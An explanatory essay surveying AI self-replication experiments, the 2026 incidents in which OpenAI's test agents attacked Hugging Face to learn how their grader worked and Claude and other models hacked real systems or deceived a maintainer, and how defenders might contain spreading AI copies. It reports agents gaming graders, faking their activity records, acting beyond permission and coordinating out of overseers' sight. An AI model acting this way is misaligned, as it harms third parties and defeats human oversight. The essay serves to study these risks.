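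From this, Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026, and small models that spread their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that they call the date a rough estimate. Zhou and Freeman also write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton quotes this sentence in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), but most headlines left it out.

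Critics objected within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The researchers' software had started the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer called the set-up "engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, as did Brandon Vigliarolo in The Register, whose headline accused Anthropic of conjuring up a threat that doesn't exist yet to stoke fears. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

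Kurtzer is right that this experiment involved no hacking. Zhou and Freeman had left each device accessible without a login, so they describe the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world. The gap between the experiment and the real world is smaller than this suggests, because the worm that Guan and colleagues built did have to break into its targets, including gadgets, and many cheap devices are badly secured. But researchers still need to measure how often a model can get into the devices people own, since the success rate in this experiment came from devices that were left open.

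The complaint about agency is valid if the experiment is meant to show that models would replicate unasked, because the agent was instructed to spread. But the experiment does show that models can replicate when instructed, and a criminal can write the same instructions.

His claim that the study showed no self-replication is harder to dismiss. GLM-5.2, the model directing the worm, ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. The worm never installed that model on the devices, and switching off the one server would have ended the experiment. A real replicator of this kind would need one model good enough to manage the spread and small enough to run on the devices it captures. In the study, GLM-5.2 managed the spread, Gemma 4 ran on the television boxes, and a 9-billion-parameter model coped with the unfamiliar hardware.

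The forecast about closing this gap is open to some doubt, even if small models improve on schedule. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in the same test would still be running at the speed of a server. On television boxes, it would have to do the same work at a fraction of a token per second, on devices whose owners may unplug them at any time. If it needed 15 boxes to run, it would have to capture 15 more to make a second complete copy, and losing one box could stop all the others in its group.

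Much smaller models fit on a single device, but they are unreliable. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights at home, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. The model followed the rules, but then issued a command to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one evening's experiment with an older model, but it suggests that models of that size are far from being able to run a long, delicate operation without supervision.

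The charge of fearmongering has some merit. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a warning about free ones suits its business, and much of the news coverage led with the smart ovens. But critics could list the study's weaknesses quickly because Zhou and Freeman had published several of them. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick read the study as a reminder to watch for when models cross such thresholds, which is probably its best use.

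Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems". Computer worms don't need AI to spread, but a model could help a worm handle a device that nobody had prepared it for.

### Money, time and copies that differ

These experiments provide little evidence about whether agents could pay for machines. Palisade's agents and both worms used computers that belonged to somebody else, at least in the experiments' scenarios. An agent could also rent computers. Air and colleagues put the price of a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and twice that to pay for a second copy as well. A competent freelancer or a fraudster could earn that much, but the experiments of 2026 did not measure whether an agent can do so reliably, month after month.

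Keeping the copies running is the least tested of the four stages, and was one of the weak points RepliBench found in 2025. Air and colleagues ended their chain after less than three hours, and Guan and colleagues ended each run after a week. No owner was trying to take back a machine during these tests.

Exact copies of a file don't vary, so selection can't favor some over others. The newest work therefore explores another way to reproduce. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) examines whether a model can write out a "genome", a program that trains a new model, which then writes out the program in turn. Most of its tests use models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch in every generation. Reproducing a large model this way would require a training run each time, while an agent that copies a file needs only somewhere to store it.

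## What did the AI break-ins of 2026 show?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to break into another company. That makes the attack better evidence of what agents will do unasked than the replication tests, in which researchers told agents to spread. The attack is also unusually well documented. OpenAI published a detailed account on August 26, and METR published its own findings the same day, after two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

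### From an impossible task to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a target program and a particular weakness in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of data, called the flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store.

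ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified weakness gives no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The discussion began on July 8, when an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in the software store and asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board by July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

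The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task without hacking the target. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so submitting it would have earned them full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and wrongly believed that the grader would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent the next few days trying to fool that check.

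One agent with a large budget of running time took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace their target program with an easier one, and others tried to find out how the grader worked. A third group worked on faking the record of their own actions. About 7% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied managed this, though only in small and obvious tests.

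To answer that question, they turned to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a flaw that let it read private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 took part in the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

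The attack faded early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed these agents, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI still knew nothing about the attack. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research machines, and their activity that day set off an alarm. The next day, OpenAI's staff connected that activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16.

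OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. Agents began leaving each other messages in the software store during training in May, and an OpenAI team noticed late that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were doing the same thing, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. When heavy use crashed the store on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier message board existed, which may help explain why its agents started another so quickly.

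### What the agents were after

Early reports, including Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents they examined from the hour when the most agents joined the attack, 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI's account gives more weight to looking up solutions. The disagreement is small, since the record of a successful run could have helped with both, and in either case the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

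These findings about motives are less certain than the counts of messages. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, most far too long to read in full, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers had no time to check the list of motives in detail, and can't rule out that the model misled them. They also couldn't question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

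The records show that many agents knew they were going beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Only three to six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents still observed some limits, though inconsistently. An agent using a hacked machine asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed.

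Approval from other agents could also overcome an agent's reluctance. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation. Agents in Vaid's experiments treated the acceptance of a cheat in much the same way.

Some agents shifted from seeking what would help their own task to collecting access and credentials that might help the group. A few gave up their own chance of passing. One was told to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning the permanent loss of its target program and almost certain failure. These sacrifices are weaker evidence of loyalty than they seem, because many of the volunteers had already seen the flag and believed the grader would fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose by helping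 the others.

### The other incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on July 30, and a fourth turned up in August. In all four, the testers had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected to the real internet. Each run involved a single agent working alone:

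- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet and broke into other people's accounts. It stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
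- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It changed its mind in its September assessment. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, altering the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier record, were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever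 way let it carry on.

The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

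The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

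Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but it had not yet assessed the records from AISI. AISI's case shows that Mythos 5 could deceive people when the task seemed to call for it. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, which probably encouraged this. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

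Other companies had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Meta said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

OpenAI had already disclosed that it took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards. Zvi praised that disclosure as candid in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. The company was less open about what it now calls the "wiki incident". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not made this public and promised a framework for reporting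 such events. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have required OpenAI to report them.

That spring, METR had examined the risk of unauthorised AI activity inside AI companies. According to a summary in BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR saw no sign that agents were seeking long-term power.

### How far did the agents get?

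| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal | Yes, fooling the grader | Partly: the assigned task, pursued recklessly | Partly: the assigned task, pursued by deceiving people |
| Action outside permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | Notes and tools, no known copying of weights | None known | Notes and accounts for later agents |
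| Lasting operation | Access that outlived individual agents | No, each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work | Four days, over several runs |
| Resistance to being stopped | Worked around technical blocks, no known resistance to shutdown | None known, and one model stopped by itself | Tried to get round a maintainer's refusal, no known resistance to shutdown |

The incidents are strong evidence for the first step of the argument, that some AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case, because fooling the grader was never part of the task. The cases in the other two columns are less clear, since the models were still trying to complete the exercises people had set them, though nobody intended the harm they were willing to do along the way.

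The evidence for the second step, a tendency to persist and multiply, is mixed. Agents sought resources that would help with many goals. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package and a phone number to open the account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Omohundro described instrumental goals like these, but here each one served a finite task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents.

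At OpenAI, the group's work outlasted its members. Agents running out of time passed their notes to others. After July 13, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the first group's conventions, including a way of signing messages to prove who sent them. On July 19, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. None of these agents needed to care about its own survival. The notes, tools and stolen access persisted, and any new agent could pick them up, much as the selection argument would predict for habits and text files.

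The agents only partly completed the third step, spreading to other machines. They left a small control program running on Hugging Face's servers, but the models directing it stayed on OpenAI's hardware. No one has reported an agent copying a model's weights to an outside machine in any of these incidents.

The companies could therefore stop the agents once they understood what was happening. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI took longer, and began stopping the tests when it investigated the July 19 alarm. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models, but it then found one more version still running, which it shut down on July 29. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding. Still, OpenAI took more than a week to find every running copy on its own machines, and finding copies on other people's machines would be harder.

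### Were the agents "rogue"?

Headlines used the word "rogue" for all of these events. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, for example, was about the AISI case. The agents in that case had permission to use the internet and never tried to break out of their closed-off environment. Critics object that "rogue" suggests a machine rebelling against its makers, when these machines were trying to do well on tests their makers had set.

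The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case of rogue AI, if that means AI operating outside the control of anyone entitled to control it. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by stopping the tests, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. Between July 8 and July 19, the agents in practice answered mostly to each other. "Rogue" is a fair description of that period, as long as it doesn't imply that OpenAI had lost the ability to switch them off.

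The word "rogue" fits Opus 4.7 less well. Its testers had told it to attack a company with a particular name, and it found a real company with that name and assumed it had permission. A human security tester who did this would be guilty of serious negligence, but few people would say the tester had gone rogue. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse, because it kept finding reasons to disregard the evidence that its victims were real.

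The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems was at least a small-scale version of insider infiltration, the type of rogue activity that Sourbut considers hypothetical. Agents had administrator access to the software store for nine days, from June 26 until OpenAI took it offline on July 5, and at least one of them created a user account that would outlast its own run. This falls short of the worrying kind of infiltration because the agents used their access to cheat on tests, and there is no sign that they were trying to establish themselves inside the company.

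### Lax security or a warning shot?

In an Associated Press report that September, the computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade attributed the incidents to lax security and to agents doing what they were rewarded for. The journalist Eoin Higgins takes the same view. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's response. Hamiel, another security researcher, urged colleagues in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) to keep the event in perspective, but agreed that AI is making real advances in hacking.

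The companies' own findings support much of this. OpenAI was not monitoring its models' reasoning during these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

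OpenAI nevertheless calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, also calls it a warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last one we get. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more incidents like it. Platformer complains in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

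The two readings conflict less than they seem to. If agents broke into a company because training had rewarded cheating, they had learned to pursue something unintended, which is the first step of the argument. OpenAI reports that attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training then reinforced them. Someone can accept this explanation and still think better security would have prevented the attack.

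The phrase "doing what they were rewarded for" is also not quite accurate, because breaking into Hugging Face earned most of the agents on the board nothing. They already had everything they needed for a perfect score by the time they attacked. They were acting on their own mistaken idea of what the grader would reward, and Højmark and colleagues had found a similar tendency in the laboratory. Correcting the grader would not have helped in this case, because the error was in the agents' idea of it.

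People still disagree about whether security can keep up. Those who blame lax security can point out that simple measures, such as acting on the June alert, would probably have been enough. Those who see a warning shot can reply that OpenAI had tested its closed-off environment, and the agents still got out through flaws nobody had known about. Both points are true of July 2026, but neither shows what would happen if more capable agents ran on machines that their developer could not switch off.

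## Could a spreading population of AI systems be stopped?

A population of AI copies grows when it adds copies faster than people remove them. If the number of copies doubles every four days and nobody interferes, the population grows by about 19% a day. It would go from a hundred copies to a million in about 53 days, or a little over 13 doublings.

If defenders find and delete a fixed share of the copies every day, growth stops once that share reaches about 16%, because 1.19 times the remaining 84% is almost exactly 1.

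| Share removed each day | Daily change in population | Result, starting from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +19% | A million after 53 days |
| 10% | +7% | A million after 136 days |
| 16% | About zero | Stays near 100 |
| 20% | −5% | Halves every 14 days |
| 30% | −17% | Halves every 4 days |

Defenders must remove the same share of copies each day whatever the population's size, but in a larger population they have to find more copies. Removing 16% a day means finding 16 copies in a population of a hundred and 160,000 in a population of a million. A late start also prolongs the clean-up. If defenders remove 20% a day, getting down to one copy takes about three months from a hundred copies and about nine months from a million.

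The four-day doubling time is only an illustration. The worm that Guan and colleagues built doubled about every 1.6 days on a network full of planted weaknesses. Defenders would have to remove about 35% of the copies each day to stop growth at that speed.

This model leaves out the limit on how many machines can run a copy. If copying slows in proportion to the share of suitable machines already taken, the population levels off. For example, if defenders remove copies at half the rate at which copies would multiply when free machines are plentiful, the population settles at half the number of suitable machines.

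The model also assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 copies are on machines from which defenders remove 30% of copies a day, and the other 100 are on machines from which they remove only 5%. Each new copy is as hard to remove as its parent. The average removal rate starts at 27.5%, and the population falls by more than half in nine days. But the hard-to-remove group grows by 13% a day, and by day 19 the population is larger than it was at the start. An early fall in the number of copies therefore may not mean that the AI is being eliminated.

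Both sides would also adapt. A single software fix might close off thousands of machines at once, and a capable model might then find another way in. Defenders would have to keep responding to new methods of spread to maintain a fixed removal rate.

### Strength in numbers

In the simple model, a large population grows at the same rate as a small one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers what happens if agents spread better when there are more of them. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. In some species this benefit is so strong that a population dies out below a critical size and grows above it.

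In Crawley and Tanaka's model, N agents work together on one attempt to gain computing resources during each interval of length τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members because they run out of resources or somebody shuts them down. The population then changes at the rate

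τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

It grows if p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks if p(N) is below it. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, which larger groups can explore more fully. This gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀, and β measures how much larger groups gain. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. A group of 16 dwindles, but a group of more than about 463 grows, although the individual agents are no more capable.

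If the model is right, a developer could find that a small group of agents can't sustain itself, even though a large group of the same agents could. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem, but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measuring how the success rate changes.

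The figure of 463 is very sensitive to β and is not a forecast. Doubling β would lower the threshold to about 86 agents, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for this kind of task. The model also assumes that usable machines never run out and that the fraction of agents lost stays constant as the population grows. A larger population would probably attract more attention, so the loss rate could rise and stop the growth again.

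A threshold of this kind would also help defenders, who would only have to push the population below it. The remaining copies would then dwindle, even if defenders never found them all. This doesn't apply to agents that can each replicate well enough alone, since even one survivor could start a new outbreak.

### METR's analysis

The best-known attempt to work through the whole process is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes wrote for METR in November 2024. In their scenario, a capable model gets out of its developer's control through an open release, theft or its own escape, and some copies end up with no human controlling them. These copies earn money, spend it on computing power and run more copies, until the population is large. The population then has to survive the authorities' attempts to shut it down before it uses its size to do serious harm.

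Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. They estimated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money. They noted that an AI might find it hard to buy data-centre chips because it is not a legal person, but estimated that graphics processors sold for gaming made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models. After speaking to outside experts, they concluded that a competent AI population could probably keep most of its machines hidden.

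Those estimates allow a rough calculation of how large the population could get. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for a suitable processor, $200 million a year would pay for between 11,000 and 23,000 processors running all year. That is a large criminal enterprise, but far short of a million copies. The calculation also assumes that the agents spend money on nothing else and that the fraud keeps working after banks and police notice it. To grow much further, the population would need other sources of income or stolen computing power.

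METR nevertheless gave this threat lower priority than some others, and that ranking is easy to defend. Once a model is widely available, companies, governments and criminals can run it too, and humans will control most of the world's computing power. A model capable enough to support itself after escaping might do more damage by staying inside the company that developed it. And "no decisive barrier" means only that no single step looked impossible, so the whole sequence could still be unlikely.

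METR's more recent work has focused on unauthorised activity inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a model might act this way because more computing power could help it convince people that it has solved a problem, a motive that has little to do with survival.

The technical obstacles to rogue replication have shrunk since 2024. In 2025, Grey and Segerie reported an estimate that autonomous replication would require a model able to complete tasks that take people weeks. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate. According to METR figures that Air and colleagues cite, the length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, 2 hours and 17 minutes would become about 37 hours, nearly a working week, after sixteen months.

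The weeks-long estimate may also overstate the ability needed for the copying itself. In Air and colleagues' demonstration, a small model spread through three prepared servers in less than three hours. Long-term ability matters more for earning a steady income and staying ahead of people trying to remove the copies. Researchers have much less evidence about these, so METR's estimate of income is more speculative than its claim that agents could learn to copy themselves.

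### Are there enough machines?

The most common technical objection is that few computers can run powerful AI. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, September 2026) quoted the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who called the idea of today's best models spreading around the world "completely unrealistic". He said those models need massive data centres just to run, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them. An expert named Watkins told Live Science that the resources required ruled out self-replication, for now, by anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos.

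The hardware a large model needs is a strong objection to the idea that it could escape. A few manufacturers make nearly all the chips that can run such a model efficiently, and most of those chips are in data centers whose owners know what hardware they have. A copy that took over some of this hardware would be occupying an expensive machine that its owner wanted to use. The police could also enter the building, or the power company could cut off its electricity.

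The shortage also gives defenders a place to look. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They concluded that the best place available to detect such systems is at the small number of cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that depends on one of these models must send a request to one of these companies for every step of its reasoning. Unusual bills and purchases of computing power could provide further evidence. But most of the companies that can see this activity are not the organisations looking for rogue AI, so Bollinger and colleagues want formal arrangements for sharing the data.

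Thickstun's objection is much weaker against small models. He told Ortutay that fears of a takeover would seem more realistic if there were evidence, even theoretical, that one of these models could replicate on other systems. The model that copied its own weights in Air and colleagues' experiments was not one of the strongest, but it needed only one suitable processor. Three weeks after Ortutay's article, Zhou and Freeman argued that even cheap household devices might soon be enough.

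The most capable models are therefore the hardest to find hardware for, while the models that could run almost anywhere are less able to earn money or outwit defenders. The objection holds as long as the models that fit on common hardware are too weak to sustain a population. Each improvement in small models weakens it, even if the largest models never leave their data centres. Bollinger and colleagues expect the same improvement to make detection harder, because outsiders can see much less of a system that runs entirely on local machines.

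### Who could switch them off?

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, gave Ortutay the opposite view to Thickstun's. "They can't unplug you," he said of an agent that found a way to run on outside hardware. He argued that such an agent would no longer depend on its developer, and would either be paying for the service itself or running without the knowledge of the people paying for it.

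Even if the developer can't unplug the machine an AI is running on, other people could. A cloud company can close an account, and an owner can wipe a server. Banks and most cloud companies also want to know who their customers are. Claude Mythos 5 met a small obstacle like this when it needed a phone number to open an email account. Such requirements slow an agent down and leave records for investigators. But they don't stop human criminals from renting servers, so they are unlikely to stop every capable AI.

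*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that once a self-sustaining population of AI systems was in the wild, no party could enforce a shutdown across all of them. The measures it suggests for organisations that run agents, such as limits on the number of agents, the resources they can use and their total spending, all have to be in place before then. If the population ran on an open-weight model, somebody could also download the model and start again after every known copy had been shut down.

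AI companies are building better ways to stop their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a new procedure at OpenAI. An AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that withdraws the credentials an agent needs for its work. Such measures might well have ended the Hugging Face attack sooner.

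Developers' controls depend on someone noticing the problem, though, and the monitors are unreliable. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Developers also can't use their controls to stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. Versions of the technology already exist, but Axios notes that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips. Even then, older chips without it would keep working for years. The proposal would be most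 useful against large models, which are already easier to contain than smaller ones.

Defenders can also use capable AI models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker arrives, and they can legally use entire data centres to do it. But a repair helps only where somebody installs it. Ortutay points out that a company like Google can strengthen its defences against such attacks, whereas schools, hospitals and water treatment plants may take years to do so.

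### How earlier outbreaks ended

Ordinary worms provide the best historical evidence on how quickly self-spreading software can be contained. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first on November 2, 1988. The usual rough estimate is that it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. A design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly and slow them severely, so people noticed it within hours. Researchers at several universities analyzed the program and circulated fixes within about a day, and the network was largely back to normal within a few days.

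The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but many people had not installed the update. Estimates of how many machines were infected at the peak in early 2009 range up to about 15 million. Security companies, internet registries and researchers formed a working group, which took control of most of the internet addresses where infected machines would look for instructions. This largely prevented the worm's makers from using the infected machines, but it did not remove the worm from them. At the end of 2011, Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million computers.

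If the peak was around ten million, the number of infected machines fell by an average of less than 0.2% a day over those three years. That is a hundredth of the removal rate needed to stop a population that doubles every four days. The comparison somewhat understates how fast defenders can remove infections, because a mostly idle worm gave owners little reason to act and some cleaned machines were reinfected. But it shows how slowly millions of separate owners deal with a problem that doesn't seem to affect them.

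Mirai, a worm from 2016, spread through cameras, home routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords. It took over tens of thousands of devices in its first day and controlled about 600,000 at its peak. That October, Mirai-infected devices attacked a company that helps browsers find websites, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. Investigators identified Mirai's three makers, who pleaded guilty in 2017. By then one of them had published the program's code, and versions made by other people kept infecting devices for years.

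In all three cases, the rapid growth ended quickly, partly because the worms ran out of machines they could exploit. Removing the remnants took far longer, except in 1988, when the internet was small and its administrators could quickly share a fix. Defenders had their greatest successes against Conficker and Mirai when they went after the people in charge or their means of giving orders. A population of AI agents might have no one in charge, and each copy might be able to decide for itself what to do next.

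Other differences favour the defenders. Mirai initially doubled in little more than an hour, while the AI systems in recent experiments took days, which gives defenders more time to respond. An ordinary worm is also tiny and can sit on a machine unnoticed for years, but a copy of a language model takes up many gigabytes and needs a lot of processing power whenever it runs, so the machine's owner has more reason to look for it.

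The old worms soon stopped growing because each had a short, fixed list of ways to break into machines and ran out of targets. A worm that plans its own attacks, like Guan and colleagues', would run out later, so the old worms' example is less reassuring than it seems. Such a worm would still be limited to machines that can run its model or reach another machine that does.

### From circuit breakers to last resorts

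Stopping an outbreak also requires people to agree on what to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a rogue AI from eliminating it. Containment takes away the computers, networks or power the AI needs to operate freely. People then have to eliminate the AI before restoring those services, or it may start up again. Either step could be very expensive.

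Gruetzemacher sorts possible responses into three classes by how much they would disrupt society. The mildest responses affect at most one data centre, and a developer can often carry them out alone. The second class includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the internet. The most severe responses shut down power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The second class works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher doubts that a widely distributed population would depend on such infrastructure, and says a swarm of only moderately capable agents would be hard to eradicate because the agents would be everywhere.

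For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Governments and companies could install these now without much political difficulty. Stopping an AI that actively resists would require a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each kept in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. A highly capable AI would be easiest to stop soon after escaping, while it still depended on a few identifiable machines.

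Governments may not be able to act that quickly. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found it was key to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response would depend on it. If the AI population doubled every four days, it would grow more than elevenfold during a two-week investigation.

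*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines what the United States could do if an AI had already spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers three options that might work globally and that one country might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

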